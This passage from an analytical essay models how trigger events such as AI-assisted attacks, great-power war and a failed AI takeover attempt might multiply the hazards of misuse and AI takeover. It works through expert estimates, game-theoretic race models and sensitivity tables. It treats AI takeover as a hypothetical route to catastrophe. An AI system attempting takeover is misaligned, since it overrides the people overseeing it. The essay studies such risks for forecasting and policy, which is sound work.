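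The months since July are also too few to show whether the rate of break-ins has changed. Suppose that comparable break-ins would otherwise happen once a year on average. The chance of seeing none in the next four and a half months is 69 percent if the rate has not changed, 47 percent if it has doubled and 83 percent if it has halved, so an autumn without any would be unsurprising in all three cases. A rise in reported break-ins would also be hard to interpret, because companies and regulators look harder for incidents after a scandal and so find more.

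### What better evidence would look like

California's vehicle reports are a good model for basic records because they have deadlines, penalties for failing to report and a count of miles driven. Similar reports for AI agents would record when each incident began, when someone discovered it, and how many hours or tasks the agents had completed. Records of failed attacks would also help, since an unsuccessful attempt can still alarm a government or teach an attacker something.

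Current laws will provide only some of the records needed to trace how one failure leads to another. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU requires reports of serious incidents for some systems but does not require authorities to combine or publish them. California's law on frontier AI covers only a handful of developers and very severe events. Even data shared between developers would miss some links between incidents. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes a group of incidents linked to Russian military intelligence that were uncovered through intelligence work, journalism and independent audits of media, not data from AI systems.

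Experiments can establish causation directly, at least on a small scale. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, built a simulated self-driving vehicle in which they can corrupt camera images or delete sensor data at times they choose. Because they decide when the first error occurs, a common cause cannot explain a rise in later errors. They note that existing public data lack the connections between system stages that such a study needs. The method suits faults inside a machine but cannot be used on relations between governments.

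To estimate such effects, researchers would need natural experiments, in which an event affects some companies or countries and leaves similar ones alone. Suppose that after an attack, one government orders its AI companies to deploy faster, and their incidents rise from 10 to 18 a year. Comparing the two rates gives a multiplier of 1.8. If incidents at similar companies elsewhere rose from 10 to 15 over the same period, the order accounts for a multiplier of only about 1.2 (1.8/1.5), and the rest probably reflects wider trends such as growing use.

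Even a clean comparison would need about 75 incidents to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubled rate at the usual 5 percent significance level, assuming equal time observed in the calm and elevated states and incidents that are otherwise independent. It would need about 310 to detect a rate 1.38 times as high.

The most important trigger events may leave no comparison group. A war between great powers would affect every major AI company at once, so researchers could compare the world only with its own past, when AI was less capable. Any multiplier they measured would apply only to survivable incidents. To use it for irreversible catastrophe, they would have to assume that a crisis multiplies both hazards by the same factor.

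## Expert judgement: the parameters needed and the sign of each effect

Nobody has measured the hazard multiplier for AI catastrophe or most of the other inputs to these models, so anyone who runs one has to ask experts for the numbers or guess them. The 30-year example needs only five inputs. A model with several triggers needs many more, and for some of those inputs, experts disagree about whether the effect is harmful at all.

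### The list of inputs

Take three triggers: a severe AI-assisted attack, a great-power war and a failed takeover attempt by an AI system. Let there also be three routes to irreversible catastrophe: misuse, war and AI takeover. At any time the effects of each trigger are either active or over, so the world can be in 2³ = 8 states short of catastrophe. A full model has a separate rate for every transition:

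- 24 terminal hazards, one for each route in each of the eight states
- 12 onset rates, because each trigger can start in the four states where it is not already active
- 12 recovery rates, because each trigger's effects can end in the four states where they are active

An expert would have to answer 48 questions like "How likely is a takeover this year if there has been an attack and a war but no failed takeover attempt?", and few people could even keep their answers consistent.

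A simpler version gives each trigger one recovery rate, one multiplier for each route and one multiplier for each of the other triggers. This halves the number of parameters to 24.

| Input | Unit | Value in the 30-year example | Number for three triggers and three routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger rates | events per year | 0.03 | 3 |
| Baseline terminal hazards | per year | 0.001 for misuse, 0.002 for takeover | 3 |
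| Multipliers from triggers to routes | none | 7 for takeover, 1 for misuse | 9 |
| Multipliers from triggers to other triggers | none | not used | 6 |
| Recovery rates | per year | 0 or 0.1 | 3 |
| Time trends | growth per year | none | up to 6 more |

The simpler version needs fewer parameters because it assumes that effects multiply. If a war triples the takeover hazard and an attack doubles it, the two together multiply it by six. In reality, an attack during a war might not raise the hazard at all, because companies have already stopped testing their systems, or it might raise it far more, because nobody is free to respond. The simpler version also assumes that the world recovers from an attack equally fast whether or not there is a war, which seems unlikely.

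With five triggers and five routes, the full model needs 320 rates and the simpler one needs 60. Even in the smaller case, 15 of the 24 inputs are multipliers, the type of input with the least evidence.

### War as a trigger

Experts have thought harder about great-power war than about any other trigger on the list. 80,000 Hours' career-advice profile *Great power conflict* gives several estimates of how likely such a war is, which convert to the following annual rates.

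| Basis | Chance of war | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| About two wars a century over the past 500 years | 80% over 80 years | 0.020 |
| The profile's best guess | One in three over about 30 years | 0.014 |
| Historical rate, adjusted in case war has become rarer | 45% by 2100 | 0.008 |

The highest rate is two and a half times the lowest, which is good agreement for this subject. The absence of a great-power war since 1945 does little to narrow the range, because even at the highest rate there was a 20 percent chance of going 80 years without one.

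The effects of a war are much less certain. The profile lists three ways in which great-power conflict could affect the long-term future, and each belongs in a different part of a multi-state model. Tension can make AI and other technologies more dangerous even if no war breaks out, so a modeller may need to treat tension as an elevated state of its own. A war could directly cause an irreversible catastrophe, which belongs in the terminal hazards. It could also reshape international institutions and the balance of power, which would change other hazards for years afterwards, and only this effect is a hazard multiplier for war as a trigger.

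The profile puts the chance that a war seriously damages the long-term future this century at between 0.05 and 2 percent. The estimate covers only direct effects, so it leaves out, for example, a careless AI deployment that happens because a war has ended cooperation on safety.

For the low end of the range, the profile assigns 0.005 percent to each of five kinds of danger, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons and AI, for a total extinction risk of 0.025 percent. The high end starts from a statistical model of past wars by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, which gives each war at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of causing extinction, or about 1.5 percent for 50 wars in a century. The profile lowers this to 1 percent because the model extrapolates to wars more than 100 times larger than the Second World War. It then doubles both ends to allow for wars that people survive but that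 leave the future permanently worse.

The high end is contested. *Can a war cause human extinction?* disputes a similar estimate by the researcher Stephen Clare, who put the chance of an extinction-level war at about 1 percent.

Ord guesses that great-power war accounts for about a tenth of all existential risk, counting both direct and indirect effects. A tenth of the 17.8 percent total from his list is about 1.8 percentage points. If the direct risk is 0.05 percent, nearly all of those 1.8 points are indirect. If the direct risk is 2 percent, it slightly exceeds the 1.8 points, so the two estimates conflict and nothing remains for indirect effects.

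The implied multiplier is therefore very uncertain. As before, the calculation assumes that a war raises every hazard on Ord's list by the same factor for ten years on average. If almost all of his 1.8 points are indirect, that factor is about 1.8 at the highest rate of war in the table and 2.9 at the lowest. If they are all direct, the factor is one, meaning war has no effect on the other hazards.

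Such judgements can also go out of date quickly. In *The Precipice*, Ord wrote that a great-power war within the decade seemed almost unthinkable. After Russia invaded Ukraine, he wrote in *The Precipice Revisited* that the situation was markedly worse than anyone had expected when he was writing the book.

### Distrust or reform

Some recent events suggest that conflict damages cooperation on other risks. 80,000 Hours notes that China withdrew from climate talks with the United States in 2022 in a dispute over Taiwan. In the same year, Russia's delegation reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, after the invasion of Ukraine worsened relations with the West. These cases show how a multiplier above one could arise, though they don't show that a catastrophe became more likely.

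For AI, the most developed argument of this kind concerns racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race between the United States and China would make both war and loss of control more likely. It would leave less time for safety research, encourage secrecy and make it harder for the two countries to work on safety together. Each side might also fear that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage, and so be quicker to attack in a crisis. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise argue that racing would increase nuclear instability and undermine safety research. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work.)

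In these arguments the race is a common cause of several dangers. It links one incident to another only if the first starts or speeds up the race, which could happen. Rendall and colleagues think that China is not obviously racing now but may feel forced to if Americans keep describing the situation as a race. An attack that Washington blamed on Beijing might also push China into racing, though that is a guess about how two governments would behave.

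A war in Taiwan might push governments to rush AI into weapons. It could also slow AI down by cutting off the hardware that AI companies need, because Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

The case for multipliers below one rests on disasters that led to reform. The *Titanic* sank in 1912, and by January 1914 the main seafaring nations had signed a convention requiring lifeboat places for everyone on board. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a closer parallel to AI because the countries involved were rivals in an arms race. Within a year, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline between their leaders and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests.

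Both examples have limits. The First World War kept the lifeboat convention from taking effect on schedule, so one trigger event undid some of the protection another had brought. The arms race continued long after the missile crisis. According to 80,000 Hours, the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986. The crisis may have made an accidental war less likely but done little to limit the damage a war would cause. People also remember disasters that led to reform better than those that changed nothing, so a list of successes overstates the average effect of a disaster.

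COVID-19 is a recent test of whether a warning leads to protection. Ord says that specialists expected a period of panic, with too much spending on biological defence, followed by neglect. Instead, spending to prepare for future pandemics was disappointing from the start in Britain and worse in the United States. People united against the threat for a few months, then split along existing political lines. Research on making viruses more dangerous carried on much as before. But scientists had several vaccines ready within a year, much faster than experts had predicted. The pandemic thus left the world better able to make vaccines quickly but more divided, and nobody has worked out the net effect. The net effect of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is just as unclear.

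Quiet periods may also raise the hazard. Rendall and colleagues worry that apparent success in aligning AI could make governments and companies complacent. They say decades without a nuclear war have already produced similar complacency, with states acting as if deterrence will never fail. If they are right, the calm hazard rises the longer the calm lasts, and a small incident could lower it by reminding people of the danger.

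Experts judging the sign of an effect can also confuse what an incident causes with what it reveals. Ord draws this distinction for climate change. Action on emissions lowered the risk, but better estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide only showed that extreme warming had been less likely all along. Forecasters would similarly learn from a failed takeover attempt that AI systems were more dangerous than they had thought. They should then raise their estimate of the takeover hazard for the years both before and after the attempt, so the increase is not a hazard multiplier.

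### A warning shot in a race

A small disaster that alerts people to a larger danger is often called a warning shot. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) uses game theory to argue that a warning shot would not by itself slow a race to AGI and could speed it up.

In Tan's model, two developers compete for a prize worth V. The first to deploy pays a cost I. The system is safe with probability π, in which case the leader takes the whole prize. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each developer D, including the one that waited. The expected payoffs are

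leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a developer compares them. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose that V is 30, I is 10, π is one half and D is 100. A developer that deploys expects to lose 45, and one that lets its rival deploy expects to lose 50, so both want to go first. If a warning shot convinces them that they would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, the expected losses become 495 and 500, so both still want to go first.

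The race speeds up if each developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Going first then also keeps the system it considers more dangerous from determining the outcome for everyone, a benefit equal to D times the difference between the two probabilities of safety. If a developer puts these probabilities at 0.5 for its own system and 0.4 for the rival's, it needs a prize of at least 10 to justify going first when D is 50. When D is 100, it would deploy even a worthless system to stop the rival. Such developers therefore race faster the more the warning shot frightens them.

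The argument is valid, but it treats a warning shot as evidence of how bad a catastrophe would be. An accident is more likely to show that systems are less safe than developers thought, and in Tan's equations that slows the race. If π falls from 0.5 to 0.25 for both developers, the minimum prize that justifies deployment doubles from 20 to 40. With a prize of 30 they would now wait, though with a prize of 1,000 they would still deploy. A company whose own system caused the accident might also conclude that its rival was safer, and the extra term would then count against going first.

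Tan also assumes that if one developer waits, the other will deploy. He contrasts his model with a 2025 model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND, a US research organisation, in which two sides choose whether to race. In their model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan says his own model describes a race already under way. Together, the two results suggest that a warning shot might help early on, when both sides can still choose restraint, but fail later.

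Tan does allow that a warning shot could work in one way, by being severe enough to make governments change the payoffs. They could hold developers liable for unsafe deployment or make the winner share the prize. In the example, promising the follower a quarter of the prize would double the threshold for deployment from 20 to 40, and an equal split would remove the incentive to go first. The sign of the effect then depends on what governments do after the incident, which the model does not predict.

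### When one response changes two hazards

A response that lowers one hazard may raise another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that better alignment may make an AI takeover less likely but catastrophic misuse more likely. Someone who wants to use AGI to seize power needs a system that reliably carries out long plans, which a misaligned system would not do. Many techniques that make systems helpful and easy to steer also make them more useful to malicious users, and designers can use those techniques to retrain a safe system for harmful ends.

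They do not think this trade-off is inevitable. For instance, research on making systems resist manipulation might reduce misuse without making takeover more likely. They describe their conclusions about specific techniques as speculative, since they examined only a few.

The trade-off concerns a property of the technology and exists even if no incident ever happens. A misuse incident could also make takeover less likely, but that is a different kind of negative relationship. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention a possible mechanism for it in a footnote: misuse can damage a company's reputation and encourage strict regulation.

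Choosing multipliers requires considering the effects on both takeover and terminal misuse. In the 30-year example, suppose that after an attack governments pay for a large alignment programme, which halves the takeover hazard from 0.002 to 0.001 but doubles the hazard of terminal misuse from 0.001 to 0.002. The total terminal hazard stays at 0.003. An expert who considered only one of these hazards would wrongly judge the attack to be protective or harmful overall.

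If governments responded by slowing the race, both hazards would probably fall. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect most social measures, including independent risk assessments and clearer liability for harm, to lower both. An expert therefore needs to know which response to assume before giving a multiplier for either route.

### What a forecast already includes

An expert's total probability for a route to catastrophe may already include the interaction that a modeller wants to add. In the 30-year example without recovery, the 15.7 percent chance of takeover includes it, with about 3.8 points coming from takeovers in a calm world and 11.9 from takeovers after an attack. Combining this 15.7 percent with the 3.0 percent for misuse, as if the two were independent, gives 18.2 percent, close to the exact total of 18.5.

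An analyst who treated the 15.7 percent as the risk in a calm world (a takeover hazard of 0.0057 a year) and then multiplied that hazard by seven after an attack would count the effect of attacks twice. The two-state model would then give a total risk of 38.6 percent, more than double the correct figure.

The remedy is to hold the forecast fixed and lower the calm hazard until the model reproduces it. The answer depends on the multiplier:

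| Assumed multiplier | Takeover hazard in a calm world | Total over 30 years | Total if no attacks occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0058 | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 0.0035 | 18.4% | 12.6% |
| 7 | 0.0020 | 18.5% | 8.6% |

All three rows match the forecast for takeover and have almost the same total, but they differ in whether preventing attacks would help. Someone who trusts the forecast therefore needs the multiplier to decide how much to spend on preventing attacks, even though it adds nothing to their estimate of the total.

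A vaguely defined estimate may also overlap with another route. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that Ord mentions deliberate misuse of powerful AI as a danger but leaves it unclear whether his 1 in 10 estimate for unaligned AI includes such misuse. If it does, adding a separate misuse route counts misuse twice, even before any multiplier is applied.

Asking forecasters for two conditional hazards would avoid most of this. They could estimate the probability of a takeover in a given year if there had been no recent attack, and the probability if there had been one the year before. The second estimate divided by the first is the multiplier, provided that forecasters ignore what the attack would reveal about dangers that already existed.

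### Uncertain rates

Experts often disagree by a factor of ten or more, and the way an analyst averages their answers affects the result. Suppose one expert thinks the hazard of catastrophe is 0.001 a year and another thinks it is 0.02. Over 30 years, the first figure gives a 3.0 percent chance and the second gives 45.1 percent. If both experts are equally likely to be right, the chance is the average, 24.0 percent. Averaging the hazards first gives 0.0105 a year and a chance of 27.0 percent. This is too high for the same reason that the result from an average multiplier was. Over a single year, the two methods agree almost exactly.

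Uncertainty can raise or lower the total for linked risks. In the approximation for small risks, the excess depends on the trigger rate times the increase in hazard, so the expected excess depends on the average of that product. This average is larger than the product of the separate averages if triggers tend to do more harm in the worlds where they are more common.

Let the trigger rate in the example be either 0.01 or 0.05 a year, and let the multiplier be either 3 or 11. The averages are still 0.03 and 7. The results, without recovery, depend on how the two go together:

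| How the trigger rate and multiplier are related | Average total over 30 years | Excess over the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty: 0.03 and 7 | 18.5% | 9.9 points |
| Unrelated | 17.1% | 8.5 points |
| High rate always with high multiplier | 20.0% | 11.4 points |
| High rate always with low multiplier | 14.2% | 5.6 points |

A positive relationship between trigger rates and multipliers seems plausible, because weak institutions would both let more attacks through and cope with them badly. The race that Rendall and colleagues describe could have the same effect. But a country that suffers frequent attacks might also get better at handling them, as people in places with frequent earthquakes learn to build stronger houses. An analyst who asks one group of experts about trigger rates and another about multipliers won't learn how the two are related, and will probably assume that they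 aren't.

### Which inputs matter most

This table doubles and halves each input to show how much the total depends on it. The baseline is the version of the example in which the elevated state lasts ten years on average and the total is 13.8 percent.

| Input | Starting value | Total if halved | Total if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover hazard in the calm state | 0.002 a year | 8.6% | 23.1% |
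| Multiplier | 7 | 10.9% | 19.0% |
| Trigger rate | 0.03 a year | 11.5% | 17.6% |
| Hazard of terminal misuse | 0.001 a year | 12.5% | 16.4% |
| Average length of the elevated state | 10 years | 12.1% | 15.5% |

The takeover hazard in the calm state matters most because it counts both on its own and as the base for the multiplier. The length of the elevated state matters least, partly because the 30-year period ends before some elevated spells do.

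A time trend can matter more than any of these. If the takeover hazard starts at 0.002 and doubles every ten years, the total rises to about 35 percent. If it halves every ten years, because safety research outpaces capability, the total falls to about 7 percent. Experts who agree about the hazard today can therefore disagree widely about the next 30 years.

The inputs are not equally uncertain, as halving and doubling each of them assumes. Applying Ord's margin of three times higher or lower to the calm takeover hazard gives totals from 6.8 to 31.0 percent. The dispute over sign makes the multiplier uncertain by a much larger factor, but varying it from 0.25 to 14 gives a narrower range of totals, from 7.9 to 19.0 percent. Better estimates of the calm takeover hazard would therefore improve the forecast more than better estimates of the multiplier.

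The multiplier matters more to someone deciding whether to prevent attacks to reduce the risk of irreversible catastrophe. With a multiplier of seven, preventing every attack lowers the total risk from 13.8 to 8.6 percent. With a multiplier of 0.25, it raises the total risk from 7.9 to 8.6 percent, because the attacks would have frightened governments into controlling AI. In that case, preventing attacks would still be worthwhile because they kill people, but it would not reduce the risk of takeover.
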